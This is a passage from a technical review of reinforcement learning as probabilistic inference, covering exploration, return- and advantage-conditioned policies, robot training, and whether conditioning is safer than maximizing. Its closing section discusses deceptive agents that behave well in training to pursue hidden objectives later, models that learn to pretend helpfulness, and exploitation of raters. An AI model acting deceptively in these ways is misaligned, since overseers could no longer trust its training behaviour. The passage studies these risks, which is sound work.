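Levine calls this structured variational inference, meaning that the approximating distribution has a prescribed form. As in RLHF, the objective is a lower bound on the log-probability of optimality. With deterministic dynamics, the best policy closes the gap between them, but in the gamble a gap remains. Before the maximum reward is subtracted, β times the log-probability is 0.816, while the best achievable objective is 0.536. The difference of 0.28 is β times the divergence from a posterior in which the gamble almost always wins.

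In variational inference, people usually restrict the approximating family because the true posterior is too hard to compute, and they would welcome a closer approximation. Here the exact posterior takes one line of arithmetic, and the approximation is better because it is restricted. The original model left out the fact that the agent can choose its actions but not its luck, and the restriction adds it. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes the optimism as "an artifact of exact inference in the model, not a feature".

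Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues argue that planning is a separate type of inference from the standard ones researchers have used for it. Marginal inference sums over all trajectories, as Levine's messages do. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) inference picks the single most probable trajectory. Marginal MAP picks the best fixed sequence of actions while averaging over possible outcomes. These can all be written as variational problems that differ only in how they weight certain entropy terms, and planning requires weights that none of them use.

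With deterministic dynamics, MAP and marginal MAP give the same answer as planning. Marginal MAP has its own weakness when the dynamics involve chance, because it fixes all the actions in advance. If an agent sees a coin land and then has to name the side, a policy that reacts to the coin is always right, but any fixed sequence of actions is right only half the time.

They tested this on 5,000 small random problems with an all-or-nothing reward at the end. When the dynamics were highly random, their approximate planning algorithm, value belief propagation, outperformed all the other types of inference, even exact versions. When the dynamics were nearly deterministic, exact MAP and marginal MAP did better. On six domains from a 2011 planning competition, value belief propagation was competitive with the best baselines on the four nearly deterministic domains and clearly outperformed a leading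 marginal-MAP planner on the other two.

These results support the claim that randomness matters, but they don't test the reversal seen in the gamble. With an all-or-nothing reward, the average of the exponential rises linearly with the probability of success, so exponentiating can't make a less reliable action look better. Another test used a problem where the agent could give up reward to reduce its need to react. Value belief propagation kept reacting and earned 1, while the marginal-MAP planner gave up reward to avoid reacting and earned 0.33.

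### Environments the agent does not know

The odds in the gamble are known. An agent that is still learning also faces epistemic uncertainty, meaning it doesn't know which world it is in. Unlike luck, this uncertainty can be reduced by trying things.

O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, object that the usual framework ignores the agent's uncertainty about its environment. Their example has N actions. The first always pays 1. The second always pays 2 or always pays −2, with equal odds, and the agent doesn't know which. The rest pay slightly less than 1. Trying the second action once shows the agent which it is. If it pays 2, the agent can keep choosing it. If it pays −2, the agent loses 3 relative to the first action, but only once, because it can then switch back. Trying the second action immediately is worthwhile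 whenever there are more than three rounds.

Soft Q-learning, a standard algorithm from the control-as-inference framework, exponentiates the expected reward of each action. The second action has an expected reward of 0, so the algorithm gives it the lowest probability. With ten actions and β = 0.1, it would try the second action about once in 200,000 rounds.

O'Donoghue and colleagues compare algorithms by regret, which is how much less total reward an algorithm earns than an agent that knew the world from the start. The best possible average regret here is 1.5. Thompson sampling, which draws a world at random from the agent's current beliefs and acts optimally for that world, has a regret of 2. Soft Q-learning's regret grows in proportion to N even at the best temperature, where it chooses almost at random, and grows much faster at typical temperatures.

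Their remedy, K-learning, applies the formula that failed in the gamble to uncertainty about which world the agent is in, instead of to luck. It first averages over luck to get an action's expected value in each possible world, then averages the exponential of that value over the agent's beliefs about the worlds. In the example, the second action's score is 0.1 × log(0.5 × exp(20) + 0.5 × exp(−20)), or 1.93, so K-learning tries it almost immediately. A gamble with known odds has the same expected value, 0.3, in every world, so it gets no bonus.

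Optimism is useful in an unknown world because an agent can avoid repeating a bad result and can repeat a good one. In a lottery with known odds there is nothing to learn, so the same optimism just loses money. The usual framework gets this backwards, because exact conditioning is optimistic about luck, while soft Q-learning is not optimistic about what it could learn.

Despite this objection, O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that the framework's algorithms work very well where exploration is not the bottleneck. But Levine's claim that the framework's benefits include a natural exploration strategy is hard to defend, because the entropy bonus spreads probability over all actions, including ones the agent already understands. In DeepSea, a grid in which only an unbroken series of moves to the right reaches the reward, soft Q-learning scaled badly as the grid grew, while Thompson sampling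 and K-learning did not. The pattern was the same with neural networks.

### Conditioning on real optimality

Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, also infer optimality but define it differently. Levine's model assigns each step a stipulated probability of being "optimal". They define a state and action as optimal if the best policy for the true world would visit that state and take that action. The agent doesn't know the true world, so it has a posterior probability for this event, which it can revise as data come in.

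The example is a chain of L states. At each state the agent can leave, which gives no reward, or move right, which gives a tiny negative reward. The last state gives a reward of 1 or −1 with equal odds, and the agent learns which only by getting there. The only plans that make sense are to leave immediately or to go all the way.

| How the agent chooses | Moves right at the first state | Moves right at later states | Expected episodes to reach the end |
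|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Q-learning | 50% | 50% | grows at least as fast as 2ᴸ |
| Probability that the action is optimal in this state | 50% | 50% | grows at least as fast as 2ᴸ |
| The same, given that all earlier actions were optimal | 50% | 100% | 2 |
| VAPOR, their approximation | 100% | 100% | 1 |

The method in the second row fails even though its Bayesian probabilities are correct. At every state, moving right is the best action in exactly one of the two worlds, so the agent moves right with probability 1/2. With 20 states, it would need about half a million episodes to reach the end. Moving right a few times and then leaving is optimal in neither world. Conditioning on the earlier actions having been optimal removes this inconsistency, because the first move right was optimal only if the end gives a reward of 1, and in that case the agent should continue.

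This posterior also avoids the error in the gamble. Tarbouriech and colleagues prove that, when the dynamics are known, some policy can produce its probabilities in the true environment. Levine's exact posterior lacks this property, since no policy makes the gamble win 99.99% of the time. If the agent knows the odds are 30%, it knows the safe action is optimal, so this posterior never gambles. If the agent thinks the chance of winning is equally likely to be 30% or 90%, the gamble is optimal in one of the two worlds, and the posterior chooses it half the time. The definition includes no reference policy or β, so once the agent knows the world, conditioning on real optimality gives the plain maximizer instead of the KL-regularized one.

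Computing the posterior exactly is intractable in most problems. Thompson sampling draws from it implicitly: Tarbouriech and colleagues prove that the average of its visits to each state and action equals the posterior probability. VAPOR approximates it by optimization. When the dynamics are known, it chooses the visit probabilities λ(s, a) to maximize

Σ λ(s, a) × [E[r(s, a)] + σ(s, a) √(−2 log λ(s, a))]

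among those that some policy can produce. Here σ(s, a) measures the agent's uncertainty about the reward. The second term encourages spreading out, as an entropy bonus does, but only over states and actions that the agent is unsure about, and it fades as σ falls.

VAPOR's regret provably grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the average shortfall per step goes to zero. In the DeepSea test, it learned faster than Thompson sampling and K-learning as the grid grew. On 57 Atari games, a simplified version for neural networks matched the peak score of a standard agent with about half as much play. It matched the peak score of the same agent with a fixed entropy bonus with about two thirds as much play. The Atari results show that directing exploration toward uncertain actions helps. They are weaker evidence for the posterior itself, because the simplified version drops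 part of the entropy term and replaces optimized temperatures with estimates of uncertainty.

### Language models, tools and people

When a language model writes text, the only randomness comes from its policy, which samples the tokens. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the old one with that token added. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) notes that these dynamics are deterministic and known in advance. The posterior and the KL-regularized optimum are therefore identical for an ordinary chatbot reply or a chain of reasoning, however long.

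This changes when the model acts on something outside itself. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) points out that tool use remains deterministic only if the tool adds no randomness, as with a calculator. A web search whose results change adds randomness, as does a person who may answer in several ways. *Agent-R1* (2025) finds the token-by-token formulation too restrictive for agents and treats each round of action and feedback as one step, with the environment supplying the next observation.

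Developers commonly train such agents with Levine's correction built in. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi et al., 2024) defines the objective for a model that uses a code interpreter as expected utility minus a KL penalty on the model's own actions in each round. The observations come from the environment's real distribution. In the code, the training loss masks tokens that the model did not write. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) uses the same convention, which puts observations in the model's context but assigns them no probability.

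Chance does complicate DPO, whose derivation reads the reward off the policy's probabilities. Over several rounds, with a reward only at the end, the exact relation is

reward = β Σ log(π\*(a|s)/p₀(a|s)) + V(s₁) + Σ (V(s′) − E[V(s′)])

The last sum measures luck, or how much better each observation turned out than the average. It is zero in a deterministic environment, but in a random one it does not cancel when two trajectories are compared. In the gamble, a win adds 0.7 to the sum and a loss adds −0.3. A method that ignores this sum treats the effect of luck as the effect of the model's actions, although much of the error averages out over many comparisons. Xiong and colleagues' version of DPO raised a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model's accuracy by 6.4 points on GSM8K, to 83.9%, and by 5.1 points on MATH, to 51.2%. But the environment was a code interpreter, which normally gives the same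 output for the same program, so these gains are little evidence of how the method would perform in random environments.

Many agents are trained on pass-or-fail rewards, which make the problem milder. Suppose an agent can fix a bug itself, which works 60% of the time, or rely on an outside service, which works 30% of the time, and it starts out choosing each equally often. If it is trained to imitate only its successful runs, it will choose the service one third of the time. Exponentiating the reward makes almost no difference, because every success has the same reward. The conditioned agent therefore never comes to prefer the worse option here, although it did in the gamble.

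The filtered model still differs from the maximizer. It uses the service a third of the time, while the KL-regularized agent uses it about 5% of the time at β = 0.1 and stops using it as β falls towards zero. Without chance, the filtered model would be the limit of the KL-regularized optimum, but chance separates the two, as it did in Qin and Springenberg's slot machine. If the developer also forgets to mask the observations, the model learns to predict that the service works every time it is called, because it always did in the successful runs.

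## Policies that are given their score as an input

A return-conditioned policy learns from failed runs as well as successful ones, unlike an agent that imitates only its successes. It learns to predict each recorded action from the state and the return, which is the total reward that followed the action. At test time, the developer enters a high return, and the policy produces the kind of action that preceded such returns in the data.

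Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the idea in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (2019). The name refers to making reward an input to the network instead of a prediction. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2019) put this into practice with commands such as earning a certain total reward within a certain time. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) explains that poor attempts are worth keeping because an attempt that earned 30 points, though a bad example of how to earn 100, shows exactly how to earn 30. The best-known version is the Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021. It uses the network architecture behind language models and takes the history of the attempt as input. After each step, the program subtracts the reward just received from the target, so the target is always the reward still to be earned.

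### What the policy conditions on

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive the policy that this training would reach with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network. It follows from Bayes' rule:

p(a|s, R) = p(a|s) × p(R|s, a) / p(R|s)

The prior p(a|s) is the behaviour of whoever collected the data, and the likelihood p(R|s, a) is the chance that action a led to return R. The formula has no temperature, and the developer controls the policy by choosing R.

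In the running example, where each answer has a fixed reward, requesting a return of exactly 1.0 gives C every time. This is the plain maximizer's policy, and conditioning on an optimality variable approaches it only as β falls to zero. Requesting exactly 0.8 gives B every time. Requesting at least 0.8 gives the filtered model, (0, 0.833, 0.167).

Conditioning on a threshold or on an optimality variable amounts to mixing exact-return policies. For a threshold, the mixture contains the policies for all returns above it, weighted by how often each return occurs in the data. For an optimality variable, it contains the policies for all returns, and each weight is the return's frequency times exp(R/β).

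The choice matters more when outcomes depend on chance. In the earlier gamble, the safe action always gives 0.6, and the risky one gives 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. If the data contain both actions equally often, the policies are:

| Condition | Chance of gambling | Actual expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Return of exactly 1 | 100% | 0.30 |
| Return of exactly 0.6 | 0% | 0.60 |
| Return of at least 0.5 | 23% | 0.53 |
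| Return of at least 0.7 | 100% | 0.30 |
| Optimality variable, β = 0.1 | 94% | 0.32 |

Requesting the highest return in the data gives the worst policy here, because agents earned that return only by gambling and getting lucky. The best policy comes from requesting 0.6, but the developer would have to know that this is the most an agent can reliably earn.

### Luck

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a bound on how far a return-conditioned policy can fall short of the requested return. Let H be the number of steps, with rewards between 0 and 1. Let ε be the largest probability, for any state and action, that the reward or next state differs from the usual one, and let α be the smallest probability, over starting states, that the recorded behaviour earns the requested return. If the target falls by the reward received after each step, the expected shortfall is at most

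ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

With ten steps, a return that 1% of recorded attempts achieved, and one surprise per thousand steps, the bound is 10.2. The highest possible return is 10, so the bound guarantees nothing. This is a worst case, but small examples show that the dependence on ε/α does occur.

Suppose one action always earns 0.99, and another earns 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. A policy asked for a return of 1 always picks the second action and earns 0.01 on average. Requesting 0.99 would fix this, but in other cases no request helps. Suppose instead that one action wins 99% of the time but the recorded policy chose it only 1% of the time, while the other action wins 1% of the time and was chosen the other 99%. Each action then accounts for half of the recorded wins, so a policy conditioned on winning chooses the better action half the time and wins half the time. That is about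 25 times the recorded success rate, but only about half of what is possible. Collecting fresh data with the new policy and conditioning on winning again, as in reward-weighted regression, would raise the success rate to 98%.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) proves a general condition for a policy trained this way to achieve its target reliably. The condition is that learning that an attempt achieved the target must not change the probabilities of the environment's responses. A high return usually fails this test. For example, knowing that a gambler finished rich makes it more likely that the gambles paid off. The condition resembles Levine's repair, which also keeps the true dynamics fixed.

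The correction, ESPER, replaces each attempt's return with an average that is less affected by luck. It first trains a network to sort the attempts into clusters. A cluster label should help to predict the agent's actions, but it should not help a second network to predict the environment's next state. ESPER then averages the returns in each cluster and trains the policy on those averages. In the gamble, a suitable clustering would put all risky choices together, whether they won or lost, and their average return would be 0.3.

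Paster and colleagues tested ESPER against a Decision Transformer and conservative Q-learning (CQL), which learns cautious value estimates from fixed data. One task was a game with three actions. One action always earns 1, while another earns 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The others were Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes leaves a column unblocked, and a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048. These are each method's best average returns, where the maximum is 1:

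| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling game | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Paster and colleagues write that the return-conditioned policy could not exceed 0.2 on Connect Four, but their table gives 0.80. ESPER does better in either case, but whether the Decision Transformer beat CQL depends on which figure is right. On 2048, training on all five million steps instead of 5% of them did not improve the return-conditioned policy, as one would expect if the problem is the target rather than the fit. ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and its adversarial training is sensitive to its settings.

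A moderate threshold can be useful despite the danger. Russo compares it with conditioning on a success whose probability equals the return, a method that never lowers expected return. The relative gain from using a threshold instead depends on how much more sharply the threshold separates the actions and how well an action's chance of passing it correlates with the action's expected return.

Russo's example has 100 slot machines. One has an average payout of 0.9, and its payouts are rarely far from that. The other 99 average 0.5, with many payouts near 0 or 1. The good machine passes a threshold of 0.8 about 92% of the time and a typical other machine about 30%, a larger ratio than the one between their average payouts. At a threshold of 0.99, the good machine passes only 1.5% of the time and the typical other machine about 6%, so conditioning now favours the worse machines.

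### Returns that are rare or missing in the data

In a deterministic environment, requesting the best achievable return gives an optimal policy if the data contain that return often enough to learn from. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that this can require an enormous dataset. In their example, the first action leads to a good branch or a poor one. In the good branch, the right action earns 1, but the policy that generated the data takes it only a tenth of the time. In the poor branch, the right action earns 0.5, and the policy takes it half the time. Earning 1 in the poor branch takes two right actions, which happens with probability 0.25, while the single right action needed in the good branch has probability 0.1. Most attempts with a moderate return therefore came through the poor branch, and conditioning on such a return favours it.

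Only a return above H/2 identifies the good branch, because the poor branch can't produce one. Getting such a return takes about 10^(H/2) attempts, or ten billion for a 20-step problem. Dynamic programming, which computes the value of each state from the values of the states that follow, needs only examples of the individual steps.

This is also why return-conditioned policies generally can't stitch together parts of different attempts. Suppose every recorded attempt from one starting point reaches a junction and takes the wrong turn, while every attempt from another starting point reaches the same junction and takes the correct one. An agent could succeed from the first starting point by taking the correct turn, but the data contain no successful attempt from there to condition on, and adding more attempts like these wouldn't change that.

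Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested the effect of data coverage on a task where an agent steers a point towards a goal in the middle of a plane. The data came from a random walk that drifted towards the top right. When the reward rose gradually towards the goal, return-conditioned policies did well, though not as well as implicit Q-learning. When a ring of negative reward surrounded the goal, the return-conditioned policies never learned to earn a positive return, because a random walk that reached the goal usually spent more time in the ring than at the goal.

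On standard benchmarks without random dynamics, dynamic programming methods did best on most datasets. Their lead was especially large in mazes, where an agent has to combine parts of different attempts. The Decision Transformer did better on a dataset of 25 human demonstrations of manipulating a pen, because the demonstrations were high quality but covered few states. Dynamic programming methods performed well again on a pen dataset with 5,000 expert attempts.

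If the requested return exceeds everything in the data, p(R|s, a) is zero for every action, so Bayes' rule gives 0/0 and the posterior is undefined. The output then depends entirely on how the network extrapolates. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that performance follows the request up to about the highest return in the dataset and then drops sharply. How unreliable the policy becomes depends on the quality of the data and the network's architecture. The paper aims only to make performance level off instead of collapsing when the request is too high.

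An optimality variable avoids this problem because every return has some probability of counting as optimal, so the posterior always exists. But conditioning on it can't target a return higher than any in the data either. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* acknowledges that its methods depend on generalization and chance to find better attempts than those already recorded.

### Repeating the process with several goals

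Upside-down reinforcement learning normally trains in repeated rounds. In each round, the agent tries to follow commands, the program labels each attempt with the result it actually achieved, and the policy trains on the relabelled attempts. In a random environment, repeating these rounds can make the policy worse even when the data and the fit are perfect.

*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two goals and two actions. Suppose each action reaches its own goal 60% of the time and the other goal 40% of the time. The best policy always chooses the action that matches the commanded goal, so it succeeds 60% of the time. If it receives both commands equally often, its data contain both actions equally often. Among the attempts that reached a given goal, 60% used the matching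 action and 40% used the other one. A policy retrained on these data copies those proportions, so its success rate is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, compared with 50% for choosing at random. Further rounds of retraining don't change this rate.

Reward-weighted regression would not have this problem. Its prior is the latest policy for the same goal, so progress accumulates. Relabelling pools the attempts at every goal, so its prior is the agent's average behaviour across those goals. Štrupl and colleagues prove that the method can't converge to an optimal policy if chance affects the final step and two goals require different actions there. If results are deterministic, the pooled prior does no harm in this example, because an action that never reaches the goal gets zero weight.

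*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* describes each round as an averaging step followed by an improvement step. In its two-task example, the averaging step lowered reward by more than the improvement step raised it, and reward fell by 13% overall. If only one goal matters, the developer can avoid the averaging by always commanding that goal. For several goals, the paper's algorithm trains a second policy that predicts actions without the goal as an input. The ratio of the goal-conditioned policy to this second policy is proportional to the probability that an action achieves the goal. The algorithm then multiplies this ratio by the previous policy for the same goal.

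The correction produced a median improvement of only 3% on an existing benchmark of goal-reaching tasks. The median improvement was 149% when the tasks had an uneven distribution of actions and 62% when they had an uneven distribution of goals. The averaging step is therefore a serious problem for some datasets, but not for the original benchmark.

### Conditioning on advantage

A policy can condition on an action's advantage instead of its return. A program labels each recorded action as positive if its estimated advantage exceeds a threshold, and the policy learns to predict actions given the label. At test time, the developer always sets the label to positive.

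Advantage is an expectation, so it averages out the luck that followed any one choice. In the gamble, the average reward in the data is 0.45, so the safe action has an advantage of 0.15 and the risky one −0.15. With a threshold of zero, conditioning on a positive advantage always gives the safe action, even though the highest return in the data came from gambling.

Averaging also removes credit for good decisions that came later. In the earlier problem with two openings, R is the start of the best plan but has an advantage of −0.15 under the old policy. Conditioning on a positive advantage therefore eliminates R, while conditioning on a return of 1 would keep it.

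Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, prove that advantage conditioning improves on the recorded policy under more general conditions. Let f be any function that is never negative and never falls as the advantage A rises. The new policy is

π(a|s) ∝ π₀(a|s) f(A(s, a))

where π₀ is the policy that collected the data. The average advantage under π₀ is zero, so under the new policy it equals the covariance of f(A) and A under π₀, divided by the average of f(A). A non-decreasing function of A can't have a negative covariance with A, so the new policy's average advantage is at least zero in every state, and its expected return is at least that of π₀.

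Taking f(A) = exp(A/β) gives the tilted distribution. A positive-or-negative label corresponds to an f that is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, which gives a filtered policy. Conditioning on the label therefore improves the policy but does not generally produce the tilted distribution.

### Guidance

Frans and colleagues raise f to a power w to adjust how far the policy moves from the data. They do this without learning f. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a positive label given an action is proportional to π₀(a|s, positive)/π₀(a|s), so the policy becomes

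π(a|s) ∝ π₀(a|s) × [π₀(a|s, positive) / π₀(a|s)]^w

At w = 0 this is the recorded policy, and at w = 1 it is the policy conditioned on a positive label. Values above 1 exaggerate the difference between the two.

One network can represent both policies. Frans and colleagues use flow matching, which turns random noise into an action through a series of small steps and is related to the diffusion models that generate images. They hide the label in 10% of training examples so that the network learns to work with or without it. At each step of generation, the network predicts one direction with the positive label and another without it. The program multiplies the difference between them by w and adds the result to the direction predicted without the label. Image generators use the same technique, called classifier-free guidance, to follow prompts more closely. The developer can vary w at test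 time, whereas changing β in advantage-weighted regression requires retraining.

With a positive-or-negative label, however, every w above zero should give the same target, because 0 and 1 stay the same when raised to a positive power. In the running example, if B and C have positive labels, the target is (0, 0.833, 0.167) whether w is 1 or 3. Frans and colleagues point this out, but found that changing w could improve performance. A likely explanation is that guidance does not sample exactly from the target. Partway through generation, a noisy action could still turn out good or bad, and a larger w pushes it further from the bad actions. The proof of improvement assumes exact sampling, so it does not cover this effect.

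Frans and colleagues compared guidance with advantage-weighted regression on 17 simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, using the same type of network and the same advantages from implicit Q-learning. Guidance had the higher average success rate on 14 tasks, the regression had the higher rate on two, and the methods tied on one. Some differences were large, such as 50.0% against 15.6% for fitting a square nut onto a peg, but many were small compared with the variation between the four training runs. They attribute part of the benefit to more even training, since the regression gives most examples in a batch very little weight.

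Guidance also works without a value function when the task is to reach a goal. A policy trained on recorded actions and the states they later led to is already proportional to π₀(a|s) Q(s, a, g), where Q measures how likely action a is to lead to goal g. Guidance raises Q to the power w. In a one-step problem, w = 3 gives the same policy as three rounds of reward-weighted regression. With several steps the two differ, because Q is still calculated as if the old policy made the later decisions.

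With w = 3, the success rate rose from 4% to 30% in the largest point-mass maze and from 13% to 37% on the task of moving a single cube using camera images. Guidance did better than conditioning on the goal alone on most of the 24 tasks, but both had success rates near zero on the hardest puzzles.

### π\*0.6: a robot that improves with practice

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, applied advantage conditioning to a large vision-language-action model. The model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for the robot's arms. The training method is called RECAP.

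The reward is −1 for each step, with a large penalty if the attempt fails. A value function learns to predict the total remaining reward from the camera images, so it in effect estimates how much longer the robot needs to finish. An action's advantage is the reward over the next several steps plus the predicted value at the end of them, minus the predicted value at the start. The program then adds the label "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the model's input. The predicted value averages over luck after those steps, but luck during them can still affect the label.

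Amin and colleagues derive this from regularized reinforcement learning. They begin with the tilted policy π₀(a|s) exp(A/β), the optimum under a KL penalty, and replace the exponential with the probability that an action counts as an improvement. Bayes' rule turns this into the guidance formula, and at w = 1 the result is simply the policy conditioned on the positive label. (They call the exponent β, although it acts as the inverse of a temperature.)

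π\*0.6 labels actions by whether their advantage exceeds a threshold, so with exact advantages its target is a filtered policy. As with other pass-or-fail rewards, this target is the small-β limit of the KL-regularized optimum, here for a reward that counts only whether an action clears the threshold. The derivation therefore does not show that π\*0.6 has the same target as the KL penalty with the original reward. Amin and colleagues prefer to adjust the threshold rather than use a large w, which can make the robot's movements too aggressive.

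The developers first trained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations with these labels. For each new task, they fine-tuned it on demonstrations, let the robot practise, and trained it again on all the data for that task. Sometimes a person took over to correct a mistake, and the program always labelled these corrections positive. Each round of training restarted from the pretrained model to prevent drift.

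The tasks were folding laundry, making a double espresso with a commercial machine, and assembling cardboard boxes for a factory. Adding data from the robot's own practice more than doubled successful attempts per hour for espresso and for varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Final success rates were above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. In one demonstration, the robot made espresso for 13 hours.

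Two experiments tested whether the method works without human corrections. In the first, the robot folded T-shirts and shorts. After two rounds of 300 attempts each, its successes per hour had risen by 50%. In the second, stricter test, the robot had to fold a shirt with its collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier model often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time.

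Amin and colleagues also trained models on the same laundry data with advantage-weighted regression and with PPO. Both produced far fewer successes per hour than the advantage-conditioned policy. The regression had a reasonable success rate but was much slower. This supports training on all the data instead of giving poor actions little weight. However, the regression started from a model that had never trained with advantage labels, so some of the difference may come from pretraining.

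*RePO-VLA* (2026) deliberately puts the robot in difficult situations, such as when an object slips, and records how to recover. It compares this method with a reproduction of RECAP's advantage-conditioned training, using the same robot model and number of training steps, and concludes that neither method is always better. RECAP depends largely on chance and human help to discover new solutions, and *ExToken* (2026) proposes a more structured way for such models to explore.

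*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of 96 robots, uses one round of RECAP as its baseline for learning from recorded data. It trains a separate value function for each task and labels only the actions above the 70th percentile of advantage as positive. In a state where 30% of the recorded behaviour has this label, a single round of conditioning can make an action at most 3.3 times as likely, however good the action is.

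### Quality labels in pretraining text

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) applies the same idea to language models. During pretraining, a program scores each sentence or line of code and puts a "good" marker before it if the score reaches a threshold, or a "bad" marker if it doesn't. The model learns to predict text after both markers, and the developer later prompts it with the good one. The goals were to avoid offensive text and personal information and to write code that follows a style guide. This conditional training reduced the rate of undesirable output up to tenfold compared with ordinary pretraining.

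The score depends only on the text, so luck can't distort the result as it did for the gambler. For a single sentence, the target is the filtered model. Over a longer text, the target differs from the filtered model because each marker describes only the sentence after it. Suppose one inoffensive opening usually leads to an insult and another does not. Conditioning the whole text on being inoffensive would make the first opening less likely, but the markers leave the proportions of the two openings unchanged and affect only the next sentence.

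The markers also made models somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, which the paper attributes to the absence of markers in that text. Including some unmarked sentences in training probably reduces the problem. When the developers added the markers only during fine-tuning, capabilities and output quality fell noticeably for the first 100 million tokens, while the model was still learning what the markers meant.

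## The claim that conditioning is safer than maximizing

Some alignment researchers draw a safety conclusion from the link between conditioning and maximizing. They argue that a pretrained language model has no goal beyond predicting text accurately, so if fine-tuning only conditions the model, developers can make it useful without turning it into an agent that seeks reward.

### The RLHF conditioning hypothesis

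The RLHF conditioning hypothesis, as defined in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, is that RLHF produces a predictive model that implements some condition on the pretrained distribution, rather than an agent. For example, the condition could be that a careful expert wrote the text. The paper calls the hypothesis "plausible, but uncertain".

If the hypothesis is true, a developer can look for a safe condition and choose a reward that leads to it. If training has instead created an agent, no choice of condition would stop that agent from pursuing its own objective. The agent might be deceptive, behaving well in training only because this helps it pursue its objective later.

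The paper argues for optimism on the grounds that next-token prediction is a simple goal. A network that predicts text well already needs a detailed model of the world. Given that model, specifying the goal of predicting the next token takes very little extra information, while specifying the goal of satisfying human preferences takes much more. The simplicity of a deceptive agent's goal therefore gives little reason to expect pretraining to favour such an agent.

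Fine-tuning weakens this argument. A model that can predict people must contain some machinery for long-term planning, and reinforcement learning might repurpose that machinery to choose the model's own outputs. A fine-tuned model also has to store its condition in its weights, whereas a prompted model is given the condition in the prompt. If the condition is complicated, storing it might take more space than storing an agent that has a simple goal and works out for itself what earns reward. The paper suggests using a KL penalty, or mixing pretraining data into the fine-tuning, to keep the model capable of general prediction.

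### Many conditions fit one reward

Even if the hypothesis is true, we may not be able to tell from the reward which condition the model has learned. In *Interactions with other approaches*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues give the example of a reward for helpfulness. The model could learn the condition "this is a very helpful AI" or "this is an AI pretending to be helpful", and both earn high reward in training. The condition is obvious when the reward is for a cat in the camera frame, but a model rewarded for images that people find beautiful could learn the condition that the world is more beautiful than expected, or that whoever made the image wants the rater's approval.

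The tilted distribution gives every answer to a training prompt a definite probability, but it leaves open how the model extends the change to other prompts. Suppose a developer rewards text with a positive tone. The model might treat the rewarded text as evidence that people are kinder than it had predicted, or that the law forbids publishing unkind text. The first explanation makes stories about strangers helping each other more likely, while the second could make them less likely.

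Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking people for the probability that an output has some property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward, so that the condition has a clear meaning. If that isn't possible, they recommend a bounded reward, which limits the size of the update.

Hubinger and colleagues base their doubts about explicit KL penalties on experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. In these experiments, training with an explicit penalty gave a higher measured reward than stopping early at the same KL divergence, but the true reward was no higher. Early stopping also regularizes the model, but the proof that training approaches a posterior does not cover it. Mode collapse is another sign that trained models do not match the posterior. Hubinger and colleagues think it might still make models safer, because pretrained models often produce text that no person would write.

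### Prompts, ratings and modest requests

Prompting is the clearest case of conditioning, because it fixes certain tokens and the model predicts the rest. It can't directly express a condition such as "raters will find this text positive" or "this text contains a valid game of chess". Fine-tuning can in principle impose any condition that the reference model sometimes satisfies, but in practice the condition must be easy to check and not too rare. For example, fine-tuning could hardly condition a model on text that begins with the factors of a very large number, because almost no sample would earn the reward.

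Some researchers therefore prefer the method behind the Decision Transformer, with human ratings of texts in place of returns. The model learns a distribution of text instead of searching for the text with the highest score, so it should keep more variety. The developer can also request a rating that people regularly earn, which makes the model less likely to exploit the raters' mistakes. Advocates concede that this is a harder learning problem and usually gives worse performance. They also concede that requesting higher ratings still leads to more exploitation, and that the advantages are less clear for agents that act in the world.

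Hubinger and colleagues compare such a model to a quantilizer, a system that picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of the reference model's outputs. If it picks from the top tenth, no output can become more than ten times as likely as it was under the reference model. A disaster with a one in a million chance would then have at most a one in 100,000 chance.

This protection comes from setting a modest target, and a KL penalty can provide it too. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) points out that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, tilting multiplies any output's probability by at most exp(1/β). This limit is about 2.7 at β = 1, which is stricter than the quantilizer's, but rises to about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

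### Should a good policy be random?

Korbak and colleagues consider it a failure when a model always gives the same answer, even if the reward is right. Critics reply that the best action is usually not random, and that a model should give whichever answer looks best given what it knows. In the running example, always giving C earns a reward of 1.0, while sampling from the tilted distribution at β = 0.1 earns 0.92 on average.

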